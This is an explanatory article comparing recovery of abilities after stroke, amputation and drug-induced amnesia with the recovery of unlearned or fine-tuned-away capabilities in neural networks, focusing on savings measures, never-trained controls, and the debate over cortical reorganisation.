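# Relearning after brain damage and the recovery of removed capabilities in neural networks

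## What it means to remove an ability, and how relearning tests what is left

Relearning after damage means recovering, through practice or training, an ability lost to injury or deliberate alteration. People often regain some speech or the use of a hand after a stroke. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and chatbots, can also recover lost abilities. After engineers delete part of a network or train it to stop giving certain answers, a little more training often restores the lost performance.

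This recovery can take far less practice than the original learning did, which suggests that the ability was never completely lost. Latent structure is anything that remains in the brain or network after an ability disappears from behaviour and that makes the ability easier to restore. But fast recovery has other possible causes, and distinguishing them from latent structure requires a comparison with a system that never had the ability.

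### Damage in brains and in networks

A stroke cuts off the blood supply to part of the brain, usually because a clot blocks an artery and less often because a vessel bursts. Neurons store almost no oxygen or fuel, so those at the centre of the affected region begin to die within minutes. The tissue around them often gets enough blood to stay alive but too little to work, and it may recover or die over the following hours. The brain does not replace the dead neurons in useful numbers, but the surviving ones can strengthen or weaken their connections, grow new branches and take on new roles. This capacity is called plasticity, and a healthy brain also relies on it for ordinary learning. A lesion is damage to part of the brain, whatever the cause, and researchers use the same word for damage to part of an artificial neural network.

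An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, a computer feeds the network examples, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Each round of adjustment is called a step, and training may take millions of steps. Networks mostly use distributed representations, in which each item, such as the fact that Paris is in France, depends on many connections, and each connection serves many items. This makes it hard to remove one item without affecting others, and damage in one place seldom removes anything completely.

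Researchers have several ways of taking abilities away from a network:

- Ablation disables chosen units or connections, usually by setting them to zero.
- Pruning deletes weights or units permanently, either to shrink the network or to remove something it knows.
- Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually brief and on a small dataset. It deletes nothing, yet an old ability can vanish because the weights behind it have moved to serve something else.
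- Unlearning, in the loose sense common in the field, changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge while keeping its other abilities. Many unlearning methods are fine-tuning with the aim reversed: they push the error on the unwanted material up instead of down.

### Blocked, partly destroyed or gone

When a patient cannot move a hand, or a model no longer answers a question, the ability may be in one of three conditions that look the same from outside. It may be blocked, with its machinery intact but cut off from the output. It may be partly destroyed, so that what remains is too weak to produce the behaviour unaided. Or it may be gone, in which case the system has to learn it from scratch.

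*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives a very small example of a block. Many network units pass on a signal only when it exceeds a threshold. In a toy network, training can push the score for one feature below that threshold, so the unit stops passing on the signal even though the score still varies usefully with the input. Restoring one number, the unit's bias, to its earlier value made the feature partly detectable in the output again. The paper does not claim that unlearning in language models works this way.

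A blocked ability can also disappear if training continues. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on strings from an invented grammar in which every symbol has several interchangeable expansions, like synonyms. They then fine-tuned it on strings that used only half of those expansions. The network soon stopped producing the dropped half. But when a dropped expansion appeared in the input, the network's internal activity still matched its activity for the remaining expansions of the same symbol. That match broke down only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

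The two losses have different causes. Training suppresses the output by pushing the weights consistently in one direction, so the distance they move grows with the learning rate (the size of each nudge) times the number of steps. The later decay comes from random jitter in the nudges, which partly cancels out, so the distance grows only with the learning rate times the square root of the number of steps. If this account is right, halving the learning rate should double the time to suppression and quadruple the time to decay, and the curves that Luo and colleagues measured at three learning rates fit that scaling. They found the same order of events in a network trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The network stopped producing French long before step 100. Its internal encoding of French lasted until about step 100, and until that encoding decayed, the network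 produced French again immediately once they returned French to the training data.

Recovered behaviour is also ambiguous. After a stroke, one person may reach for a cup by extending the arm just as before. This is restitution, a return to the old way of doing the task. Another person may lean forward from the waist and hook the cup with a stiff hand. This is compensation, in which the task is done in a new way or by other parts of the brain. Both people would score the same on a count of cups lifted, but only the first recovery is much evidence that the old skill survived. An experimenter therefore has to look at how the task is done as well as whether it is done.

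### Savings

In *Memory* (1885), the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described a way to detect a memory that a person can no longer recall. A person learns a poem by heart and half a year later cannot recall it. Relearning it still takes less time than learning it did at first, and less time than learning a similar poem of the same length would take now. Some memory of the poem must have persisted, and the time saved measures how much.

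Ebbinghaus measured the time saved in relearning by experimenting on himself. He learned rows of 13 nonsense syllables until he could recite each row twice without a mistake, waited, and relearned them to the same standard. He ran 163 of these double tests, most of them with eight rows each. The saving, as a share of the original learning time, was 58 per cent after 19 minutes, about a third after a day and about a fifth after 31 days. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, repeated the experiment with Dros as the only subject, which took about 70 hours of learning and relearning. Their curve was much the same, except that Dros saved only 4 per cent after 31 days.

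The arithmetic is simple. If a list took 25 repetitions at first and takes 20 the next time, the learner has saved 5 out of 25, or 20 per cent. It is less obvious why time saved should equal memory left, and Murre and Chessa (2023), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, supply a derivation. Assume that memory strength grows at a constant rate *v* during study, so that *L* seconds bring a list to the required strength *vL*. After a delay, a fraction *f* of that strength remains. Relearning for *R* seconds has to make up the rest:

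*vL* = *f* × *vL* + *vR*

Dividing by *vL* and rearranging gives *f* = (*L* − *R*)/*L*, which is the savings score. This result does not depend on the memory's initial strength.

Treating a savings score as the fraction of an ability that survived assumes that learning proceeds at a constant rate. If learning stalls and then suddenly speeds up, a saving of 0.8 need not mean twice as much memory as a saving of 0.4. Networks often learn this way. In the original training that Luo and colleagues ran, the error fell in drops separated by plateaus. Savings scores for networks are therefore safer for ranking cases than for stating how much of an ability survived.

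Murre and Chessa also pass on an older complaint, that people get better at learning lists as they go, which inflates the saving. Ebbinghaus dealt with this by practising for a long time before he started to count. With strokes there is a more basic problem, since nobody recorded how many attempts the patient needed as a child to learn to hold a spoon. His comparison with the similar poem offers a way round both difficulties. Instead of the learner's own past, the yardstick can be a never-trained control, a comparable system that never had the ability and learns it from nothing. The savings score *S* is then

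*S* = 1 − (cost of relearning / cost for a never-trained control)

The training needed can be measured in minutes, attempts, training steps or examples, provided both systems reach the same standard. In an invented example, a damaged network regains a skill after 50 steps of retraining, and a never-trained control needs 1,000 steps to reach the same level. Then *S* = 1 − 50/1,000 = 0.95, so the damaged network needed 95 per cent less training than the control. A score of zero means that it relearned no faster than the control, and a negative score means that it was slower.

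### What makes relearning fast, and which control can tell

The network may have saved those 950 steps because traces of the ability survived. Or related knowledge that nobody removed may have helped, as an Italian speaker who has forgotten every word of Spanish will still learn it faster than a beginner who knows neither language. The task may also be so easy that any reasonable learner would pick it up in a few tries, in which case the recovery only looked remarkable because nobody had timed a learner new to the task.

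A never-trained control settles the matter of ordinary fast learning. If the newcomer also needs only 50 steps, *S* is zero and there is nothing to explain. Murre and Dros raise the extreme case of a person who learns a list in a single pass and forgets it ten minutes later. Relearning also takes one pass, whatever the person has retained, so the measure has no room to register a difference. (They describe this as perfect savings, but by their own formula equal learning and relearning times give zero.)

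The score depends heavily on the choice of newcomer. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a high score against it could come from surviving traces of the target ability or from related knowledge. A stricter control is a newcomer that has had all the other training and missed only the target. If this newcomer needs 60 steps in the invented case, *S* drops from 0.95 to 1 − 50/60, or about 0.17, and most of the apparent memory turns out to have come from the other training.

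Experimenters can also retrain the system on some of the lost items and test it on the held-out ones. If a network has lost a hundred invented birthdays, retraining it on fifty cannot teach it the other fifty, so any of those that return were probably still in the weights. The items have to be arbitrary, because a network may otherwise infer the missing ones. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (1998) distinguishes recovery from generalization by whether the effect depends on the original learning.

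The most direct control is to inspect the tissue or the weights. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied 12 unlearning methods to make an image classifier forget one class, such as birds, and located the internal features that mark that class. They then pushed those features towards their values in the original model, deliberately overshooting by a factor of ten. After most of the methods, recognition of the forgotten class rose sharply, often from zero. After the method that resets whole layers, it stayed at zero throughout.

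One of their 12 methods was retraining without the birds, which should have removed the ability cleanly. This classifier started from a model with broad earlier training on images, and then trained only on the classes to be kept. It recognised no birds at all. When the test wrote feature values from the original model into it, it recognised between 95.7 and 99.6 per cent of them, depending on the layer. Jang and colleagues conclude that general visual features from the earlier training had survived, so a model "never trained" on a class may still have related knowledge that helps it recognise that class. However, because the test supplies the original model's values, a high score shows that the later layers can still use those features, which is weaker evidence than showing that the altered model still produces them by itself.

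Inspection can also correct the opposite mistake of treating slow relearning as proof of erasure. In the grammar experiment, Luo and colleagues retrained their fine-tuned networks on the full grammar and compared them with a network starting from random weights. When retraining began between the fast suppression and the slow decay, the fine-tuned networks relearned the higher-level rules much faster than the random network learned them. By the latest starting point, that advantage was mostly lost. The lowest-level rules took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch at every starting point, even where their internal encoding was still intact, because retraining first had to undo the suppression. The comparison used a single random seed. Even so, a relearning score at or below zero is compatible with a good deal of structure surviving under suppression that is hard to undo.

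### Unlearning and untraining

Describing a control as never trained leaves open what training it should have missed. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that the literature uses "unlearning" for two goals, and that the answer depends on which goal is meant. Both goals start from a forget set, a collection of examples that someone wants removed from the model.

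Untraining removes the influence of the particular examples in the forget set, and the result is compared with a model trained on everything else. Unlearning, in the narrower sense, removes the whole behaviour or concept that those examples represent. The comparison is then with a model trained without any example of that behaviour, including the many that nobody put in the forget set. A person who wants their own records out of a model is asking for untraining, while a developer who wants a model to lose a dangerous skill needs unlearning and has only a sample of the relevant data to work from.

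They illustrate the difference between untraining and unlearning with a model that classifies shapes. The forget set holds two circles and one star. The remaining data contain several more circles but few other stars. After perfect untraining, the model still gets the two circles right, because the other circles were enough to learn from, but it gets the star wrong. After perfect unlearning of "being a circle or a star", it fails on all circles and all stars.

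So a perfectly untrained model may keep the ability in full. If the model had not memorised the examples, it needs almost no untraining, and relearning quickly afterwards, or not needing to relearn at all, is no sign of failure. The same result would count heavily against a claim of unlearning, which is judged against the stricter never-trained control. Confusing the two goals causes practical problems. Triantafillou and colleagues point to experiments on corrupted training data in which methods built for untraining failed badly when the experimenters had identified only part of the corruption.

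They acknowledge that their definition of unlearning has limits. In practice nobody can list every example of a behaviour in a large dataset. Some abilities, such as detecting edges in images, may arise from so many different examples that there is no sensible subset to leave out, in which case the reference model cannot be defined even in theory.

*Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) proves, for a simple network, that retraining without even an arbitrarily small share of the data can produce features that the full-data model never had. With some examples missing, the retrained network learns another way to do the task. An altered model could therefore lose every trace of the deleted examples and still not match the retrained network, because it never learned the features that the retrained network learned in their place.

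## Monkeys and people who regain the use of a hand after a stroke

### Squirrel monkeys and food wells

A hand that works again after a stroke must be working through surviving brain tissue, or moving in a new way. The best-known experiments on how this happens used squirrel monkeys. In *Neural Substrates for the Effects of Rehabilitative Training on Motor Recovery*, Nudo and colleagues (1996) caused a small stroke in the motor cortex, the part of the brain where weak electric currents most readily produce movement. They then retrained the monkeys to use the affected hand.

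The monkeys had to pick food pellets out of wells in a plexiglas board. The largest well was big enough for the whole hand, and the smallest for only one or two fingers. Healthy monkeys are poor at this at first, but within a week or two they collect 500 to 600 pellets a day, according to *Recovery after brain injury* (Nudo, 2013).

The researchers mapped the hand area of the motor cortex before the stroke and again after recovery. They lowered a fine glass electrode into the cortex of a sedated monkey, passed a current of at most 30 microamperes, and noted which joint moved. They repeated this at several hundred sites, a quarter of a millimetre apart. The map has patches for the fingers, wrist and forearm, with the elbow and shoulder around them. It shows which movement each site can trigger, which is not necessarily what the animal uses that site for.

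The stroke destroyed about 30 per cent of the hand map. Training began five days later, while a jacket with a closed sleeve kept the monkeys from using their good hand. They were compared with monkeys that had recovered on their own, described in Nudo and Milliken's *Reorganization of movement representations in primary motor cortex* (1996). Friel and Nudo's conference paper *Comparison of the Effects of Different Rehabilitative Strategies* (1998) added a group that wore the jacket but had no training. In *Behavioral and neurophysiological effects of delayed training following a small ischemic infarct*, Barbay, Plautz and colleagues delayed the training for a month.

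| Monkeys | Hand map outside the lesion | Skill at the wells |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from day 5 | Kept, with an average gain of about 10% | Back to normal after 3 to 4 weeks |
| No training | Less than half its size at 1 month, about 75% at 4 months | Back to normal after about 2 months |
| Jacket, no training | Shrank as much as with no treatment | Variable, perhaps slower than with training |
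| Trained from 1 month | Shrank despite the training | Similar to early training |

Wearing the jacket forced the monkeys to use the bad hand in the cage, yet it did not protect the map. Practice at a demanding task did. But the map is a poor guide to the skill, because monkeys whose hand area had shrunk still recovered. Nudo, Plautz and Frost (2001), in *Role of Adaptive Plasticity in Recovery of Function After Damage*, acknowledge that the monkey studies had not shown any difference in motor ability between trained and untrained animals. They suggest that the groups were too small, the lesions too mild, or the measure too crude, since it only counted how many times a monkey bent its fingers to get a pellet. The conference paper lists four trained monkeys and three untrained ones, and the untrained ones came from a separate study. (A magazine report, Discover's *Exercising the Brain*, gives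 five untrained monkeys.)

In that report, Nudo said that the untrained monkeys found new ways to cope, while the trained ones relearned the old skill. In the terms of the previous section, training would lead to restitution and a lack of training to compensation. But the evidence does not fit this division neatly. *Recovery of Motor Function After Focal Cortical Injury in Primates* (Friel and Nudo, 1998) compared the movements that monkeys used before and after a stroke, and its subtitle refers to compensatory movements during rehabilitative training. Nudo, Plautz and Frost report that monkeys do sometimes regain their original way of moving, but that this happened after very small strokes with mild, temporary deficits.

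Calculating savings from the animal's own past also gives an odd result in these experiments. Healthy monkeys in Nudo's training studies reached a plateau in 10 or 11 days, while the monkeys with strokes needed two to three weeks of practice to get back to normal, so on this rough comparison they saved nothing. But the calculation treats all of that time as learning, when the injured brain was also healing. The untrained monkeys are more informative because they returned to their old level without the course of practice that monkeys new to the wells need. Much of the skill had therefore probably survived the loss of 30 per cent of the hand map. None of the four groups was a never-trained control, which would have met the wells for the first time after the stroke.

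### What happens in the weeks after a stroke

Some early recovery requires no learning. The tissue around a stroke swells, and the swelling and inflammation can disturb regions some distance away. The review *Understanding the Mechanisms of Recovery and/or Compensation following Injury* notes that the resulting deficits may fade over time. Some of the damage at the edge of the stroke is also reversible. When experimenters cut off blood flow in the mouse cortex, neurons can take less than ten minutes to lose the tiny spines that receive signals from other neurons. Nudo reports that the spines return if blood flow resumes within an hour.

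Regions that the stroke did not damage can also become less active because they have lost the signals they normally receive from the damaged area. The neurologist Constantin von Monakow named this diaschisis in the early twentieth century, and *Diaschisis as Cerebello-Cortical Loop Dysfunction in Acute Ischemic Stroke* describes brain scans that consistently show it in patients. It can affect far more tissue than the stroke itself. *Compensatory Relearning Following Stroke*, a review of work in rodents, cites an experiment in which the area of less active cortex was still about 13 times the size of the dead tissue at a late stage. As these regions recover, abilities that depend on them can return.

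*Neuron type-specific optogenetic stimulation for differential stroke recovery in chronic capsular infarct* reports an experiment that supports this link. Animals with a stroke deep in the brain received two weeks of light stimulation aimed at particular types of neuron. In two of the stimulated groups, activity in the silenced cortex rose, and the animals with the most activity there improved the most in movement, as one would expect if the stroke had blocked part of the ability rather than destroyed it. But diaschisis cannot be the whole explanation, since Nudo, Plautz and Frost point out that it sometimes persists after substantial recovery.

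A connection between two surviving neurons tends to strengthen when the first repeatedly helps make the second fire. A stroke also weakens inhibition, the signalling that makes neurons less likely to fire, so existing weak connections may now have an effect. New growth follows over the next weeks. In rats, a protein found in growing nerve fibres increases around the stroke between days 3 and 14, and a protein found at the junctions between neurons increases between days 14 and 60. In mice, the formation of new dendritic spines peaks after one to two weeks and continues for up to six.

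In squirrel monkeys with a stroke in the hand area, long new fibres grew from the premotor cortex to the area that receives touch from the hand. The premotor cortex lies in front of the motor cortex and also helps to control movement. Healthy monkeys have almost no such connection. Nudo suggests that the connection may restore the supply of touch information to the motor system, but he adds that nobody knows whether it works, or whether it helps or interferes.

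A patient may also avoid using a hand that has become usable again. In experiments that began in the 1960s, surgeons cut the nerves that carry sensation from one arm of a monkey, and the monkey stopped using that arm. When experimenters restrained the good arm months later, the monkey began to use the other one again. The psychologist Edward Taub called this learned non-use. In his explanation, early attempts to use the arm fail, the failures discourage further attempts, and the habit of not using the arm continues even after the animal could use it again. *The functional significance of cortical reorganization* (Taub, Uswatte and Mark, 2014) describes the therapy that grew out of this work, in which patients practise intensively with the weak hand. The therapy can bring substantial improvement many years after a stroke. If Taub's explanation is right, some patients can do more with the weak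 hand than they usually do.

### The proportional recovery rule

People differ greatly in how much they recover. In 2008 Prabhakaran and colleagues scored the arm movements of 41 patients one to three days after a stroke and again three or six months later. They used the Fugl-Meyer scale, which runs from 0 to 66 for the arm and mostly rates whether the patient can make particular movements normally. Age, sex, the site and size of the stroke, the timing of the second test and the first score together explained 47 per cent of the variation in recovery.

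Some of the patients with the worst initial scores had recovered very little. A statistical test marked them as outliers, and once the researchers removed them the explained variation rose to 89 per cent. The remaining patients had regained about 70 per cent of what they had lost:

gain = 0.7 × (66 − first score)

A patient who starts at 26 has lost 40 points, so the rule predicts a gain of 28 and a final score of 54. If the rule held whatever therapy patients received, recovery would seem to be a biological process to which practice adds little. Patients who do not fit the rule may lack a surviving pathway from the motor cortex to the spinal cord. In 2015 Byblow and colleagues linked the rule to the condition of this pathway, which they tested by applying a magnetic pulse to the cortex and checking for a response in the affected arm.

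In 2019 two groups, Hope and colleagues and Hawe and colleagues, argued that the strength of the pattern was largely a statistical artifact. The gain is the final score minus the first score, so correlating the first score with the gain partly correlates the first score with itself. The scale also has a maximum score, which leaves mildly affected patients little room to gain points.

Suppose that four patients first score 10, 25, 40 and 55 out of 66 and finish at 60, 64, 64 and 60. The correlation between their first and final scores is zero. But they lost 56, 41, 26 and 11 points and regained 50, 39, 24 and 5, and the correlation between points lost and points regained is 0.99. Because everyone finishes near the top, the gain depends almost entirely on the first score. Hope and colleagues showed that the correlation between loss and gain becomes extreme whenever final scores vary much less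 than first scores, whatever the true relation between first and final scores.

Chance can also produce a figure close to 70 per cent. Suppose the losses in a large group of patients are spread evenly between 0 and 66 points, and each patient regains a random share of the loss, from none to all. The average share is a half, and loss and gain already have a correlation of about 0.65. Leaving out everyone who regained less than 40 per cent raises the average share to 70 per cent and the correlation to about 0.9. Hawe and colleagues made a similar point with computer simulations of random recovery. Prabhakaran and colleagues did not use such a cut-off, but the patients they removed were all poor recoverers, and removing such patients also tends to raise both numbers.

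Kundert and colleagues, including Krakauer, who co-wrote the 2008 paper, replied that the data still largely supported the rule as a description of patients in general, and that the critics had concentrated too much on predictions for individuals. The arithmetic partly supports them. When final scores are unrelated to first scores, as in the four-patient example, each extra point lost goes with one extra point gained, whereas the rule predicts 0.7. Rearranged, the rule predicts a final score of 46.2 + 0.3 × the first score. This is a definite claim about outcomes, but a much less impressive one, since it means that most patients finish fairly high and those who started better finish somewhat better.

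In 2020 Bonkhoff, Hope and colleagues reanalysed data from 385 patients in six studies, correcting for the ceiling effect. Among the patients who supposedly fit the proportional recovery rule, they still found some recovery in proportion to the loss, but their model explained only 32 per cent of the variation. When they included all the patients, the best model explained 53 per cent, and it predicted more improvement for patients who initially had more function left. This fits the idea that recovery builds on what survives, but it leaves much of the difference between patients unexplained.

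### A time window for retraining

Growth around a stroke peaks in the first weeks, so practice might do more good then than later. The monkeys that trained late are often cited as evidence for this. *Cortical Plasticity during Motor Learning and Recovery after Ischemic Stroke* infers a critical window because training a month after the stroke no longer prevented the hand map from shrinking. But those monkeys regained their skill about as well as the monkeys that trained early, so the result is evidence of a window for changing the map, but little evidence of one for regaining use of the hand.

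In CPASS, a randomised trial published in 2021, Dromerick and colleagues assigned 72 stroke patients to ordinary care alone or with 20 extra hours of arm training, using activities the patients chose themselves. Depending on the group, the extra training began within 30 days of the stroke, at two to three months, or after at least six months. One year after the stroke, everyone took the Action Research Arm Test, a 57-point test of grasping, gripping, pinching and larger arm movements.

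Patients who started at two to three months scored 6.9 points more than the ordinary-care group. Those who started within 30 days scored 5.3 more, and those who waited at least six months scored 2.4 more, which chance could easily explain. A difference of about 5.7 points is the usual minimum for a benefit that patients would notice. The results therefore favour training in the first few months, but the trial had fewer than 20 patients per group, too few to establish exactly when the most responsive period begins or ends. Because the test mainly rates how well patients complete tasks, better compensation could account for some of the gain.

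In a 2016 study, Zeiler and colleagues used mice to test the idea of a window. They trained the mice to reach for and grasp food, then caused a stroke in the motor area for the forelimb and waited seven days before retraining. After 19 days of practice, the mice still performed below their old level. The researchers then caused a second stroke, in a nearby premotor area, and started retraining a day later. The mice were back to normal within nine days.

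The second stroke had destroyed more tissue, in an area that the same group had earlier found to support recovery from the first. If the window explanation is right, the second injury set off another period of heightened plasticity, and the brain could again benefit from practice. After 19 days of retraining, these mice seemed to have permanently lost part of the skill, yet their remaining brain tissue could support all of it. A plateau short of full recovery may therefore mean that the conditions for learning have changed, even when the necessary structure is still there.

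### Whether spared cortex takes on new functions

The older explanation of recovery is that a neighbouring region takes over the work of the damaged one. In 1917 Leyton and Sherrington removed the arm area of the motor cortex in chimpanzees and saw substantial recovery within a month, but stimulating the cortex next to the removed area did not produce hand movements. Glees and Cole reported the opposite result in 1950. In monkeys that had lost the thumb area, stimulating the adjacent cortex came to produce thumb movements.

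Later work on touch made takeover the dominant view. Merzenich and colleagues amputated one or two fingers from monkeys and mapped the area of cortex that responds to touch on the hand. Within months, most of the area that had responded to the missing fingers responded to the neighbouring ones. Pons and colleagues examined monkeys whose arms had lacked sensation for 12 years and found that touching the face activated the entire former arm area, 10 to 14 millimetres across. In people who had lost an arm, Flor and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between the amount of remapping and the severity of pain in the missing limb. Taub, Uswatte and Mark present these results as overturning the earlier belief that the adult brain is fixed.

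Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, argue that these experiments are not evidence of reorganisation, although the field interpreted them that way. By their definition, genuine reorganisation requires that a region receives a new input or drives a new output, that it performs a computation it could not perform before, and that the change affects behaviour. In their view, spared regions in every known case only strengthened capacities they already had.

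Part of their argument concerns how researchers draw the maps. A typical map assigns each spot to whichever body part activates it most, even if the spot also responds to others. When one finger stops sending signals, the map reassigns its spots to the body parts that activate them next most, although the signals from those parts may not have changed. They cite an experiment in which researchers numbed volunteers' index fingers with an injection and saw the neighbouring fingers "invade" the index finger's territory on a brain scan. The researchers found the same "invasion" in scans from before the injection when they left the index finger out of the comparison. In the monkeys, too, much of the remapping appeared immediately after surgeons cut a nerve, far too soon for new connections to have grown.

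The spread of the face into the arm area seems to begin below the cortex. When experimenters silenced the brainstem relay that normally carries signals from the hand, the arm area stopped responding to the face. It kept responding when they silenced the cortex's face area. So the arm area was still receiving signals by its old route, and the change had occurred before the signals reached the cortex.

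Nobody had scanned the same people before and after an amputation, so it remained unclear whether the hand's own map survives one. In *Stable Cortical Body Maps Before and After Arm Amputation*, Schone, Maimon Mor and colleagues (2025) scanned three adults who were about to lose an arm. They scanned each person twice before the operation and two or three times afterwards, with the last scan between six months and five years after the amputation. In the scanner, the participants moved their fingers one at a time, pursed their lips and flexed their toes. After the operation, all three could still feel the missing hand. They moved its phantom fingers, and muscles in the remaining part of the arm contracted as they did so.

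Each finger's pattern of activity before amputation correlated with its pattern six months afterwards at between 0.68 and 0.91. A program trained to tell the fingers apart on the earlier scans identified phantom finger movements on the last ones with 90 per cent accuracy in one participant, 89 per cent in another and 67 per cent in the third. The third participant had already had trouble moving the hand before the operation and was last scanned five years after it. The lip area did not expand towards the hand area in any of the three. Another 26 people, who had lost an arm more than 23 years earlier on average, showed no sign of slow expansion either.

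Schone and colleagues, who include Makin, conclude that amputation does not trigger large-scale reorganisation. Their evidence about the hand map is strong, even with three participants, because each served as their own control. It is less decisive against the monkey experiments, in which researchers measured responses to touch on the face and could not ask a monkey to move a phantom hand. They note that some researchers believe preservation and reorganisation can coexist. A hand area could in principle keep its old map and also become more responsive to the face. In any case, amputation leaves the cortex undamaged, whereas a stroke destroys part of the map.

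For stroke, Makin and Krakauer rely first on Nudo's own monkeys, which recovered whether the hand map grew or shrank. They conclude that growth of the map is a by-product of training. In rats, movement improves before the map changes, as the title of *Rehabilitative Training Promotes Rapid Motor Recovery but Delayed Motor Map Reorganization* (Nishibe, Urban and colleagues, 2014) indicates. This order is hard to reconcile with the view that the map causes the improvement. The review *Identifying the role of the reticulospinal tract for strength and motor recovery* describes a stronger case. After a severe lesion of the elbow area, macaques had regained reaching at close to their old speed by 16 weeks, although the elbow's representation had not returned anywhere on the damaged motor cortex. The brainstem's connections to the arm had become stronger instead.

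Makin and Krakauer also describe mice in which a stroke destroyed the patch of cortex for a single whisker. Neurons in the neighbouring patches did not switch to that whisker. Some had already responded to it before the stroke, and their responses grew stronger, but only after the experimenters plucked the other whiskers to force the mice to rely on that one.

A second injury or a temporary block can show which region a recovered skill now depends on. In two monkeys that had partly recovered after losing the whole hand area of the motor cortex, silencing the remaining motor cortex with a drug made no difference, but silencing the premotor cortex brought the deficit back. Makin and Krakauer stress that the premotor cortex controls the hand in healthy monkeys too, so recovery did not require it to acquire a new function.

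The best opposing evidence comes from rats. Nudo, Plautz and Frost describe an experiment in which rats lost the forelimb area on both sides of the brain and recovered with the help of electrical stimulation that rewarded them for using the limb. A forelimb area then appeared where the earlier map had shown none. The larger it was, the better the rat performed, and destroying it brought the deficit back. These results meet the condition about behaviour and apparently the one about a new output. They do not show that the tissue gained a new computation, because weak connections to the forelimb could have existed all along without appearing on the first map.

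Newer work has the same gap. In *Functional near-infrared-spectroscopy-based measurement of changes in cortical activity in macaques* (2020), researchers damaged the fibres that carry movement commands down from the cortex, retrained the monkeys, and found regions that became more active with recovery. Silencing those regions undid the recovery. *Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy Reveals Functional Rewiring between Macaque Motor Areas* (2025) reanalyses the recordings from two of these monkeys and interprets the changes as rewiring between motor areas. Both results show that the regions matter after the stroke, but showing that they took on a new function would also require establishing what they could do before the injury.

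## Mice whose lost memories could still be switched on

When an animal has a stroke, researchers mostly have to infer what survived from how well it recovers. In some mouse experiments, they have looked for the surviving memory trace directly. These mice had lost a memory to a drug or a brain disease, not a stroke, and the neurons involved were still alive, so researchers could make them fire and see whether the memory came back.

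For more than a century, people have asked whether amnesia erases the record of earlier events or whether the record persists but present experience can no longer revive it. *Forgetting, Reminding, and Remembering* quotes an early writer on amnesia who thought the two explanations equally likely and saw no way to decide between them. Neuroscientists call the physical record of a memory an engram, a term Richard Semon introduced (Josselyn and Tonegawa, *Memory engrams*, 2020).

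### Tagging the neurons behind a memory

A mouse that gets electric shocks to its feet in a particular cage learns to fear that cage. It freezes when it is put back there, and researchers measure the memory by the share of time the mouse spends motionless.

To find the neurons involved, researchers use a gene called *c-fos*, which switches on in neurons that have just been very active. In engineered mice, it also turns on a second gene, which a virus has carried into the hippocampus, a region needed for remembering places and events. The second gene makes a protein that lets blue light trigger the neuron. Doxycycline, an antibiotic in the mice's food, keeps the second gene off. If researchers withdraw the antibiotic a day before training and restore it afterwards, only neurons active in that window are tagged with the protein. Some of those will have been responding to the home cage. An optic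 fibre can later deliver light to the tagged neurons.

*Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* describes the basic result. Mice froze in a harmless cage when light activated neurons that had been tagged in another cage, where the mice received shocks. Mice that had explored that other cage without getting shocks did not freeze.

### What a protein blocker removes and what it leaves

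A memory that lasts for days normally requires neurons to make new proteins soon after learning. Anisomycin, a drug that blocks protein production, causes amnesia in mice if given right after training, but not if given a day later. In 2015 Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) combined the drug with tagging of neurons in the dentate gyrus, the part of the hippocampus where signals from the cortex arrive. Right after the shocks, the researchers injected eight mice with anisomycin and ten with salt water.

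| Test | Salt water | Anisomycin |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, shock cage | Froze strongly | Froze much less |
| Day 2, different cage, light off | Did not freeze | Did not freeze |
| Day 2, different cage, light on | Froze | Froze as much as the other group |
| Day 3, shock cage | Froze | Still froze much less |

The mice made the tag in about as many neurons as usual at a dose of the drug that still caused amnesia, even though the tag is also a protein and the drug might have been expected to block it. The result also held with a different protein blocker, with fear of a tone instead of a cage, and eight days after training.

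Two control experiments show that the light alone does not frighten mice. Mice whose neurons were tagged in a cage where they had received no shocks did not freeze under the light. In another group, the researchers silenced CA1, a later stage of the hippocampus, during training. These mice received shocks and had their neurons tagged, but activating the tagged neurons afterwards did not bring back a memory. This group is close to a never-trained control because the mice went through the same procedure without storing the memory properly.

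In the mice that got salt water, tagged neurons had stronger synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to each other) and more dendritic spines than their untagged neighbours. In the anisomycin mice, tagged and untagged neurons were indistinguishable in both respects. But anisomycin did not affect the pattern of connections. In both groups, tagged neurons in the dentate gyrus were more likely to connect to tagged neurons in the next region, CA3, than to untagged ones.

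The researchers concluded that the pattern of connections stores the memory, while stronger synapses let ordinary cues trigger it. If so, the drug blocked recall without destroying the memory, much as information can remain readable inside a language model that no longer outputs it.

### Mice with Alzheimer's genes

Roy, Arons and colleagues (2016), in *Memory retrieval by activating engram cells in mouse models of early Alzheimer’s*, looked for the same kind of block in mice carrying human gene variants linked to Alzheimer’s. At seven months, these mice remembered the shock cage after an hour but not after a day. When light activated their tagged neurons, they froze as much as healthy mice. When they were returned to the shock cage without light, they still didn't remember it, even after repeated sessions of stimulation. Their tagged neurons had fewer spines than normal, but the connections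 between tagged neurons in the dentate gyrus and in the cortex that feeds it seemed normal. By nine months the mice failed even the one-hour test, which suggests that they no longer formed the memory properly.

The researchers then tried to repair the synapses. A day after training, they used the light-sensitive protein to stimulate the nerve fibres that carry signals from the tagged cortical neurons into the dentate gyrus. Over three hours, they delivered bursts of light at 100 pulses per second, a pattern that strengthens synapses and makes spines grow. Spine density returned to normal, and the mice again froze in the shock cage without light stimulation. For comparison, healthy mice froze for about 49 per cent of the test and untreated Alzheimer's mice for about 20 per cent. The improvement persisted six days after training.

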